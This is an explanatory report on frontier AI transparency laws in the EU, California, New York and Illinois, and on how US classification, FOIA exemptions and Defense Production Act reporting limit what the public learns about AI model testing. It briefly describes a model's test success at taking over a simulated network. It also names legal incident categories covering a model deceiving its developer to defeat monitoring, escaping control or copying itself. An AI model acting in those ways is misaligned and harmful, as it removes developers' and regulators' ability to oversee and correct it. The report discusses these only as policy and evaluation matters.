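# AI transparency laws and national security secrecy

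## Public, confidential and classified information about AI

AI transparency laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to publish how they test those models and keep them secure. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws, but parts of the US government now treat assessments of the same models as secret. A typical example of the information at issue is a 2026 test result from the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests advanced AI. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model, from the US developer Anthropic, was the first to take over a simulated company network from start to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

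The simulated attack has 32 steps, and the AI Security Institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. Its testers had early access to the model, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. They published the scores with the reasons for caution: the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The result therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access. The post advises readers to install security updates, control access and keep logs, and it contains no attack instructions. In a later test by the Institute, a newer version of the same model completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

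Because the Institute published its result, a hospital's IT manager could read it and schedule updates sooner. A researcher could object that an undefended network is too easy a test. A foreign intelligence service could also learn which company had such a model and roughly how good it was.

If the result had gone only to a regulator, the regulator could have asked Anthropic for more tests or passed a warning to another agency. CSET, a Georgetown University think tank on technology and security, describes such a route, in which a coordinating body receives a report of increased hacking ability and forwards it to the Department of Homeland Security. The hospital would then learn of the result only if an official decided to share it.

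If the result were classified, even fewer people could see it. Officials with a security clearance could use it to protect government networks, but the researcher could not check it, and the developer might not learn what the government had found about its own product.

### Models and the documents about them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Today's frontier models will be ordinary in a year or two. Because capability is hard to define in a statute, lawmakers often identify frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them.

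Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For language models, a common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learned from). A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anyone who knows the compute and either the number of parameters or the number of tokens can estimate the other, so a published figure can help outsiders estimate an unpublished one.

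A safety framework is a document in which a developer describes how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. California calls it a frontier AI framework. Developers wrote the first ones, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, voluntarily. OpenAI's version, which CSET treats as representative, covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and the risk that AI systems improve themselves.

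A transparency report is a document that a developer publishes with a new model, describing the model's uses, tests and risks. A system card or model card can serve as one; companies used these names for such documents before any law required them. A developer makes its promises in the framework, and the transparency report provides some of the evidence on whether it kept them, so a reader usually needs both.

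### Three ways of handling the same information

A disclosure mandate legally requires a developer to publish information about its models or practices. Confidential reporting means giving information to a government body that must keep it from the public but does not classify it. Under classified handling, state secrecy rules restrict information to people with a security clearance and a need to know. The table compares the three, using US law for the penalties.

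| | Publication | Confidential reporting | Classified handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may see it | Anyone, including foreign governments | The receiving officials, and others with whom the law lets them share it | People with a clearance and a need to know |
| Who decides | Lawmakers set the topics; the developer writes the text and makes any redactions | The developer claims confidentiality; the agency judges the claim when someone asks for the record | An official with classification authority |
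| Penalty for a leak | None for published text; the developer can sue over what it held back | For a federal employee, a fine, up to a year in prison and loss of the job | For national defense information, up to ten years in prison; also loss of clearance |
| Who can challenge the decision | The regulator, and critics in public | A member of the public in court; the developer too, to stop a release | People with lawful access, an appeals panel, and a member of the public in court |

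The one-year penalty comes from the federal Trade Secrets Act, which applies to government employees who disclose business information without authority. The ten-year penalty comes from the Espionage Act, which covers information "relating to the national defense", a category that overlaps with classified information but is not identical to it. "Confidential" is also the name of the lowest level of classification in the United States, below "secret" and "top secret", but a company's confidential report to a regulator is normally not classified.

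US classification rests on Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in December 2009. The order sets four conditions for classifying information. An official with the authority to classify must make the decision. The government must own, produce or control the information. The information must fall in a listed category. Finally, the official must judge that a leak could damage national security and be able to describe the damage. The second condition limits how far the government can classify a private company's own work.

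Someone who lawfully holds classified information can challenge its classification internally. The IT Law Wiki describes two further checks: the director of the government's Information Security Oversight Office can order declassification, and an interagency panel hears appeals. The panel's members represent the Defense, Justice and State departments, the CIA and the National Archives, so most come from bodies that classify a great deal themselves. Congress could write stricter rules but has mostly let the executive branch set them. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* suggests lawmakers may want to examine this practice.

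In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which directs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of AI models. The process includes a threshold above which the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates a model as a "covered frontier model". Developers and researchers receive the assessments only "as appropriate". A separate, voluntary framework lets companies give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before other selected partners receive them. The order rules out a mandatory licence for new models. It also gives nobody a right to enforce its terms in court, so a developer that disputes its model's designation would need some other legal ground.

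The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) pointed out that a secret threshold lets the government widen or narrow the scope of its review without public notice. Christopher Koopman, head of the think tank Abundance Institute, complained that a company cannot opt out of the designation even though the rest of the scheme is voluntary (Breaking Defense, 2026).

Officials can also keep information from the public without classifying it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models, used to publish assessments. In June 2026 officials told it to stop publishing them while the government carried out the new order, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued testing models. By November the government had renamed the unit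 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. That month, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the unit had stopped publishing research and had no permanent leader.

### Trade secrets, business information and state secrets

Three kinds of protected information often get the one label "sensitive", though the law protects a different party in each case.

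Trade secret law protects a firm's information if it has economic value because competitors do not have it and the firm takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer's recipe for training data could qualify. The firm can sue a former employee or a rival that takes the secret, and federal prosecutors can bring charges. Theft for the benefit of a foreign government carries up to 15 years in prison.

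The category of confidential business information protects firms that report to the state. It includes trade secrets and more ordinary material, such as customer lists, that firms hand over on the understanding that officials will not pass it on. Without this protection, firms would have reason to report as little as the law allows.

Classification protects the state. A firm's commercial interest has no bearing on whether information is classified, and the firm cannot waive the secrecy even if it wants to publish how its model performed.

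One model can involve all three kinds of information. Suppose a developer invents a way to draw out a model's full hacking ability during tests. The technique is a trade secret inside the company. A written description of it becomes confidential business information when the developer sends it to CAISI. If the NSA then runs its own benchmark on the model, the score is classified. A demand to "publish the safety tests" could refer to any of these, and the objections to publishing each are different.

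### Freedom-of-information law

Freedom-of-information laws let people ask a government for its records. In the US, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires federal agencies to release records on request unless one of nine exemptions applies (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 2026). Even then, agencies must release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt part. The Act covers records that agencies hold, not documents that exist only on a developer's own servers. When a developer sends an agency a confidential report, the information in it therefore becomes subject to FOIA for the first time, at least in principle. Whether the public can obtain it then depends largely on three exemptions.

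Exemption 1 covers classified material. Under the statutory test, as given in FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 1*, an executive order must authorise the secrecy and the material must be "in fact properly classified" under that order. A classification marking is therefore not enough, and a judge can examine whether the agency followed the rules. In practice, judges give agencies wide latitude in deciding what would harm national security.

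Exemption 3 covers material that another statute protects. That statute must either leave the agency no discretion or set particular criteria for withholding, according to the *Overview of Exemptions* from the Treasury's alcohol and tobacco bureau (TTB). Agencies often cite the National Security Act, which protects intelligence sources and methods. In a September 2025 ruling summarised by the Justice Department (2025), the court observed that Exemptions 1 and 3 call for different analyses, but that in this case both depended on whether release would reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods.

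Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court read it broadly in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), holding that commercial information is confidential at least where the owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has assured the owner that it will stay private. A company does not have to prove that release would cause it competitive harm. Almost any unpublished test result from an AI developer could meet the first condition, and a promise from the agency would meet the second.

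A current lawsuit shows how the exemptions accumulate. On 7 August 2026 the advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the text of the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409, in *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026). It sued on 1 September, arguing in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products, with no oversight from Congress or the public. The first response was 132 pages long, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus found nearly everything of substance redacted, in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026).

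On 30 October the government produced a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and the reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny, a small outlet that read the government's letter, reports in *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) that the government withheld all 30 records, totalling 60 pages, in full. For the seven-page framework, the government cited Exemptions 1 and 3, along with Exemption 5, which covers internal deliberations and legal advice. It cited Exemptions 1, 3 and 4 for 28 messages to AI companies naming "trusted partners" with early access, saying that the names came from confidential customer lists. To obtain one of those messages in full, Protect Democracy would have to defeat a national security claim, a statutory claim and a commercial claim. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims.

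The group received the refusal 84 days after making its request, while a lawsuit was under way. Other requesters wait longer. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, the backlog of requests reached a record in fiscal year 2025, when even a simple request to the Department of Education took 171 days on average.

### The dispute over disclosure

The details that let outsiders check a developer can also be useful to a rival state. A full account of how a company tested its model lets researchers judge whether the tests were hard enough, but it may also help a competitor copy the methods. A description of the company's security lets customers and lawmakers decide whether it is adequate, but an attacker may use it to find weaknesses. Defenders can use capability scores to prepare for what is coming, and a foreign military may use them to learn what to expect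 and when. The size of each benefit and harm depends on the level of detail and on what the rival already knew.

Some of the disagreement is about which item should stay secret. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works". The order leaves room for that position because it classifies the benchmark and the threshold but does not designate the framework as classified, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out. Apart from any concern about foreign states, test questions may also need protection because models learn widely distributed tests, as an executive at the testing company Scale AI explained in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. A model that has already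 seen the questions will score better than it should.

CSET sees some merit in each approach. It wants developers to publish enough evidence for outside experts to form their own opinions, and would let a government body receive the more sensitive reports. It accepts that officials may want to keep rivals uncertain about frontier capabilities for a time, but warns that too much secrecy could create mistrust between states.

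Most participants lean towards one of three positions. Supporters of publication want developers to disclose by default and redact only on narrow grounds, because outsiders catch errors that companies and officials miss or prefer to ignore. Supporters of confidential reporting want sensitive details to go to a government body that can question the developer and act on the answers, without making them public. Supporters of classified handling want state secrecy rules to cover assessments of dangerous capabilities, because they expect hostile states to exploit anything shared more widely.

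## What current AI laws make public and what they let developers withhold

The laws that cover frontier developers in the EU, California, New York and Illinois combine publication with confidential reporting. Developers publish their general approach to severe risks and summaries of what they found. They send officials some of the more sensitive material, and the laws protect most of it from requests from the public. The three state laws let developers keep much of the most sensitive detail inside the company.

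California passed the first state law, and New York and Illinois copied most of its wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as using the same "core regulatory template". The laws differ mainly in their deadlines, how much detail they require and who checks the result.

### What California makes developers publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The count includes fine-tuning (later training that adjusts an existing model) and other material changes, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which are those that, together with their affiliates, had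 more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

SB 53 covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The law therefore doesn't require a developer to disclose that its model discriminates against job applicants.

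Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework covering ten topics. They must describe how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what they do when a model crosses one, how they use outside testers, and how they manage the risks of models used only internally. They must also describe the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. Weights are a trained model's parameters, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's permission.

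This duty on weight security is the one most likely to worry a security officer, but it requires fairly little detail. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" weight security, but not to disclose network diagrams, the names of security products or the location of servers. A developer could probably comply by writing that it limits who can reach the weights, encrypts them and watches for large transfers, all of which any competent attacker would already assume.

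Developers also have a reason to keep their frameworks general. A company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so each specific promise creates a possible violation. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) cites holding developers to their safety commitments as an advantage of mandated transparency. This applies only to the commitments they write down, and the penalty could discourage them from writing down many. If a developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so readers can at least see when a company weakens a promise.

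The other main public document is the transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Every frontier developer must list the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators took part and the other steps they took under the framework.

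SB 53's list omits training compute, the number of parameters and the amount of training data. Readers can infer from the existence of a report that the model's training probably passed 10²⁶ operations, but not by how much. The law also lets developers decide how detailed their summaries are. A developer with a result like the AI Security Institute's for Claude Mythos Preview could publish the score, or perhaps write only that the model can attack weakly defended networks. The law encourages but does not require disclosure that meets or exceeds industry best practice.

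A developer must publish a report on a model only if it deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party other than an outside evaluator. A developer that keeps a model for its own researchers therefore does not have to publish a report on it, however capable the model is.

### What California receives in confidence

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to the Office. The Office must limit access to staff with "a specific need to know the information". This resembles the need-to-know rule for classified information, but the staff need no security clearance.

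Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the Office. The California Legislature listed four kinds:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

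The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 15-day report can be very short. It includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved.

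SB 53's wording on model weights is rather odd from a national security standpoint. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly, and no one was physically harmed, the theft would not count as a critical safety incident. The law's whistleblower section uses a wider definition that includes damage to property or its loss. It protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents and who take a concern to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, but not employees who go to a newspaper.

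California officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity or national security. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about incidents, and must omit anything that would compromise those same interests. The report will probably be the public's main official source on what developers have reported.

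### Redaction and public records in California

SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with other federal or state laws. The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

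If a company removed a paragraph about the hardware that stores its model weights, it would have to leave a note, perhaps stating that it removed a description of storage equipment because attackers could use it. If even mentioning equipment revealed too much, the company could write something vaguer. Readers would still know that the company had redacted something, so a journalist or the Attorney General could ask about it.

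Developers do not need approval before redacting. The word "necessary" gives the Attorney General grounds to challenge an excessive redaction in court, and the five-year rule keeps the evidence available. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. For the published documents, however, SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification, because it does not require developers to routinely send the unredacted framework or transparency report to any official.

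Developers can also withhold a lot without redacting anything. The law requires summaries and general descriptions, so developers don't have to note or justify the absence of details they never included. The main legal limit is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A summary that mentioned only tests with reassuring results might break that rule, but one that merely lacked detail probably would not.

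Three provisions of SB 53 limit what developers must disclose about federal involvement with their models. First, developers may redact information to comply with federal law. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA may share a classified assessment with a model's developer, who could not lawfully publish it and could omit it on this ground. Second, SB 53 yields where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a developer, so an agency that buys or tests a model could use secrecy terms in the contract to override part of the state's disclosure mandate. Third, the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so developers need not assess or report what a federal agency lawfully does with their models.

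The confidential incident reports, assessments of internal use and reports from employees are exempt from the California Public Records Act. The exemption applies to each report as a whole, whereas a federal agency answering a FOIA request must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. California's constitution requires legislators to justify limits on public access, and they said the reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Their finding did not mention foreign intelligence, although the law elsewhere allows withholding on national security grounds.

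### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53, the same ten framework topics and the same summaries in the transparency report. It repeats SB 53's redaction rule almost word for word, including the grounds for redaction, the duty to explain and the five years of storage.

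California requires a framework that describes how a developer "approaches" each topic, while New York requires one that "describes in detail" how the developer "handles" it. This small change could matter to the dispute over secrecy, because a single paragraph on weight security might be enough in California but too little in New York. A developer that thinks the extra detail would help attackers could leave it out in California, but in New York it would have to redact the detail on the cybersecurity ground and explain the redaction.

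New York also has a much shorter deadline for incidents, requiring developers to report them within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's. Reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services. The Paypers, a trade publication, identifies this office as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT). A new research center at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review developers' frameworks.

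DIGIT can share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies, and the copies remain exempt from New York's freedom-of-information law. In the New York State Senate's text, the exemption for the original internal-use summaries mistakenly refers to reports under section 1421, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. A requester might try to exploit the mistake, though the legislators' intention is clear and a court could well follow it.

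New York could expand public disclosure without another vote in the legislature. The Act lets DIGIT consider further reporting or publication requirements, including for information about an incident after it happens. Large developers must also file a statement naming their significant owners, and DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must publish frameworks from January 2028 and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they comply with the duties on frameworks and transparency reports. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial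 interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result.

The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. To protect secrets, the developer can restrict note-taking and copying, impose confidentiality, and require the auditor to read the documents on the developer's premises. The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it fell short, and how well its internal controls work.

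Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Illinois also lets those officials see the audit report on request, still subject to redactions on the same grounds as in California and New York. A private auditor will therefore ordinarily see more than the state does. The auditor can check whether a redaction hides a failure to comply, and officials and the public will have to rely on the auditor's judgment.

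Illinois, like New York, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments and the auditor's working papers from its Freedom of Information Act. It also exempts any unredacted audit report that officials hold, so legislators evidently expected that officials might sometimes obtain one. In both states, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

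### What the EU publishes and what the AI Office keeps

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models, once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This is a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws, so a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would exceed the EU threshold but none of the state ones.

Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, explain that the Act limits sensitive information to narrower audiences, who receive it under confidentiality. Authorities can obtain technical documentation, companies that build on a model get the information they need to use it, and the public gets a summary of the training content.

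Under Article 53, that public summary must be "sufficiently detailed", but its main purpose is to help copyright holders and others with a legal interest in the data. The Commission's template covers the main data collections and the websites the developer took the most material from, and it gives the volume of data in broad ranges. An outsider could not estimate the training compute with any precision from those ranges. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, Compliance, and Confidentiality* recommends high-level summaries to comply without exposing trade secrets, but also reports the argument that companies should have to justify secrecy under a public interest test.

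The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while respecting trade secrets. Being on the list suggests that a model's training compute passed 10²⁵ FLOP, but it is weak evidence of anything more exact because the Commission can also designate models on other grounds.

The figure itself goes into the technical documentation, which the developer must give to the AI Office on request. It covers the model's architecture, parameter count, training process, data, compute and energy use. For models with systemic risk, it also includes evaluation methods and results. A developer must separately notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. European officials can therefore obtain nearly all the numbers that the state laws let companies withhold.

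The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out the details of safety work. Independent experts drafted it to help developers comply with the Act. The Code is voluntary, and developers can show compliance in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Its chapter on safety and security applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. Those that sign it give the AI Office a safety framework and, for each model, a report on its risks, its evaluations and the measures that protect it, including its weights.

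The public has a much weaker claim to these documents. Signatories publish summaries only if and as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. California's rule is nearly the opposite, since the developer must publish its framework and justify each redaction. A large developer that operates in both the EU and California must therefore publish a framework anyway, and the AI Office also gets the unredacted detail.

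Incident reports also go to officials. The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and the Code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days, even if nobody has been hurt. The three American states do not require this information.

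The EU's duties still apply when a frontier developer keeps a model for internal use. According to the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The recitals describe an exception for other models that a company uses only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The state laws deal with internal use through the regular summaries of catastrophic risk.

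### Confidentiality and national security in the EU

Article 78 of the Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and others who apply the law to keep what they learn confidential. This duty protects trade secrets, confidential business information, public and national security, and classified information, among other interests listed in *Recital 167*. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and they must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it. They may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

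A member of the public can still request documents under the EU's general access rules. The Commission can refuse to release commercial information unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure, and it must refuse where release would undermine public security. A requester can therefore at least argue that the public interest outweighs a commercial secret, whereas California's blanket exemption for confidential reports does not allow that argument.

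Companies can also use confidentiality as an excuse to withhold information. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that they may claim basic features of a system as trade secrets, which can obstruct the Act's transparency duties for high-risk systems. Article 78 does not settle that problem, because it governs what officials do with information once they have it, and a company may resist handing it over.

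The Act also does not apply at all to AI systems that a company supplies, or an agency uses, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private contractor does the work. This exclusion is in Article 2(3), which also preserves the member states' responsibility for national security. If a company builds a targeting system on top of its general-purpose model and sells it only to an army, the Act does not cover the targeting system, but it still covers the underlying model if the company also offers that model to civilian customers.

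Police and border agencies do not get the same exclusion, but the public learns less about their systems. The Act sets up a database in which providers register high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Most entries will be public. Entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control systems contain less information and go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. The database lists particular applications of AI, so it would reveal little about a frontier model.

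### Who receives each type of information

None of these laws gives the public a legal right to an exact compute figure, a full set of test results or a detailed account of weight security. The table shows who receives each type of information. "States" means California, New York and Illinois once their laws are fully in force, and the EU entries on safety reports assume the developer has signed the Code of Practice. The last column covers information that a developer has no routine duty to give anyone, though an investigator might still obtain it.

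| Type of information | Public | Regulator | Nobody outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No figure. Coverage by a state law implies more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and a place on the EU list suggests more than 10²⁵ | EU: the figure, on request | States: the figure |
| Evaluation results | States: summaries, with redactions. EU: a summary, only if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | EU: methods and results | States: full results and test methods, except what an Illinois auditor needs to see |
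| Weight security | States: a description of practices for unreleased weights, with redactions | EU: the protective measures for each model | States: technical details, except what an Illinois auditor needs to see |
| Incidents | States: anonymized annual information | California: reports within 15 days. New York and Illinois: within 72 hours. EU: within 2 to 15 days | States: events outside the definition, including weight theft that injures nobody and causes no catastrophic harm |
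| Internal use | States: the general approach, in the framework | States: summaries, normally every three months. EU: information under the general duties on models with systemic risk | States: the full assessments |

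## Reports on large training runs under the Defense Production Act

Before any state passed an AI transparency law, the federal government tried to collect much of the information that those laws now let companies keep private. Starting in January 2024, the Commerce Department asked American developers about their largest training runs, including planned ones. The companies' answers were confidential and never made public.

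### Who had to report under Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to do so (Federal Register, 2023). These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report it.

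Nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it is trained, so the order used training compute as a stand-in until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations, which California, New York and Illinois later used too. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, it was 10²³, presumably because such models can become useful or dangerous with far less compute.

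The reporting threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of that size could perform 10²⁶ operations, enough to make a model reportable, in about 12 days at full speed or about a month at 40% of that speed.

Developers had to tell the government about:

- training that was under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
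- who owned and held the model weights, and the physical and cybersecurity measures that protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model fail or misbehave, and what the company had done in response.

Until the government issued guidance on red-team testing, the reported results had to include those from any tests of whether a model could help people obtain biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. Owners of clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

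State regulators receive much less than this, and they get neither a list of planned training runs nor the locations of clusters. A foreign intelligence service would probably value a list of planned American training runs more than anything California requires developers to publish.

Section 4.2 also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential uses in cyberattacks. The reports would at least identify the customer and disclose that the training run existed. American officials evidently wanted this information about foreign developers, so a foreign government may well want it about American developers.

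### The power to survey industry

The legal basis for the developers' reports was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President direct parts of American industry for national defense. Presidents have used the Act to put government contracts ahead of private ones and to finance new production. The executive order relied on the President's separate power under the Act to demand information from companies.

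Section 4555 of title 50 of the U.S. Code lets the President require reports, inspect records and property, and take sworn testimony. In 2003, Congress specified that this power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Officials must first define the scope and purpose of an inquiry and establish that no federal agency already has adequate data. Anyone who willfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

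The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department unit that also runs export controls, uses this power. It regularly surveys industries on topics such as employment, supply chains and finances. In November 2026 the Department of War announced that the Bureau would help survey about 500 manufacturing entities on 3D printing. Newsroom America lists this item under the Act.

Critics doubted that a law about industrial capacity was the right basis for reports on AI safety. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University pointed out that concerns about broad social harms, including discrimination and job losses, had driven the order, but its testing and reporting requirements relied on a Cold War defense law.

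The Bureau answered this kind of objection by tying each category of information to defense. It argued that makers of weapons and surveillance equipment were adopting AI, so the government needed to know how many companies could supply it, whether their models were reliable and whether hostile states could steal or disable them. This reasoning is fairly strong for requiring reports on computing clusters and the security of model weights. It is weaker for requiring the results of tests of whether a model can copy itself, although the Bureau argued that the government also had to prepare for adversaries who misuse American models. The dispute became largely moot when the order was revoked in January 2025.

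### The Act's confidentiality clause

Section 4555(d) makes information confidential if the President deems it confidential or if the company that supplied it asks for confidential treatment, which the company can do without giving a reason. Nobody may then publish or disclose the information unless the President determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". The penalty for willful disclosure is the same as for refusing to report: a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. This penalty applies to any person, whereas the Trade Secrets Act applies only to government employees.

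Section 4555(d) gives companies stronger protection than Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act because a company's request is enough to make its information confidential. Under Exemption 4, an agency or a court still has to decide whether commercial information is confidential. An agency could probably also cite section 4555(d) to withhold the information under Exemption 3.

The clause lets the President override confidentiality only when keeping the information secret would harm national defense. A general public interest in the information is not enough. For example, if a report showed that a model could disable power stations, the President could release it so that their operators could prepare. A report showing only that a company had misled its customers about safety would have to stay confidential.

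The clause does not mention Congress. Until 1992 it had a second paragraph that expressly let Congress and its committees see records from a price-control agency of the early 1950s. With no similar wording for the AI reports, a committee that wanted to read them might have had to argue that giving information to Congress does not count as disclosure.

### From a single survey to quarterly reports

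The Bureau issued a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. It covered companies that the Bureau had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) sets out the Bureau's September 2024 proposal to make the reports an ongoing requirement and change some of the order's thresholds.

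| | Executive Order 14110 | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10²⁶ operations | The same |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10²³ operations | The same threshold, in a separate survey |
| Clusters: maximum speed | 10²⁰ operations per second | More than 10²⁰ operations per second |
| Clusters: network connection | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
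| Clusters: location | Machines in a single data center | No such condition |

Requiring a faster network connection would have excluded some clusters. Dropping the single-site condition would have added others, since an owner could no longer avoid reporting by spreading well-connected machines over several buildings.

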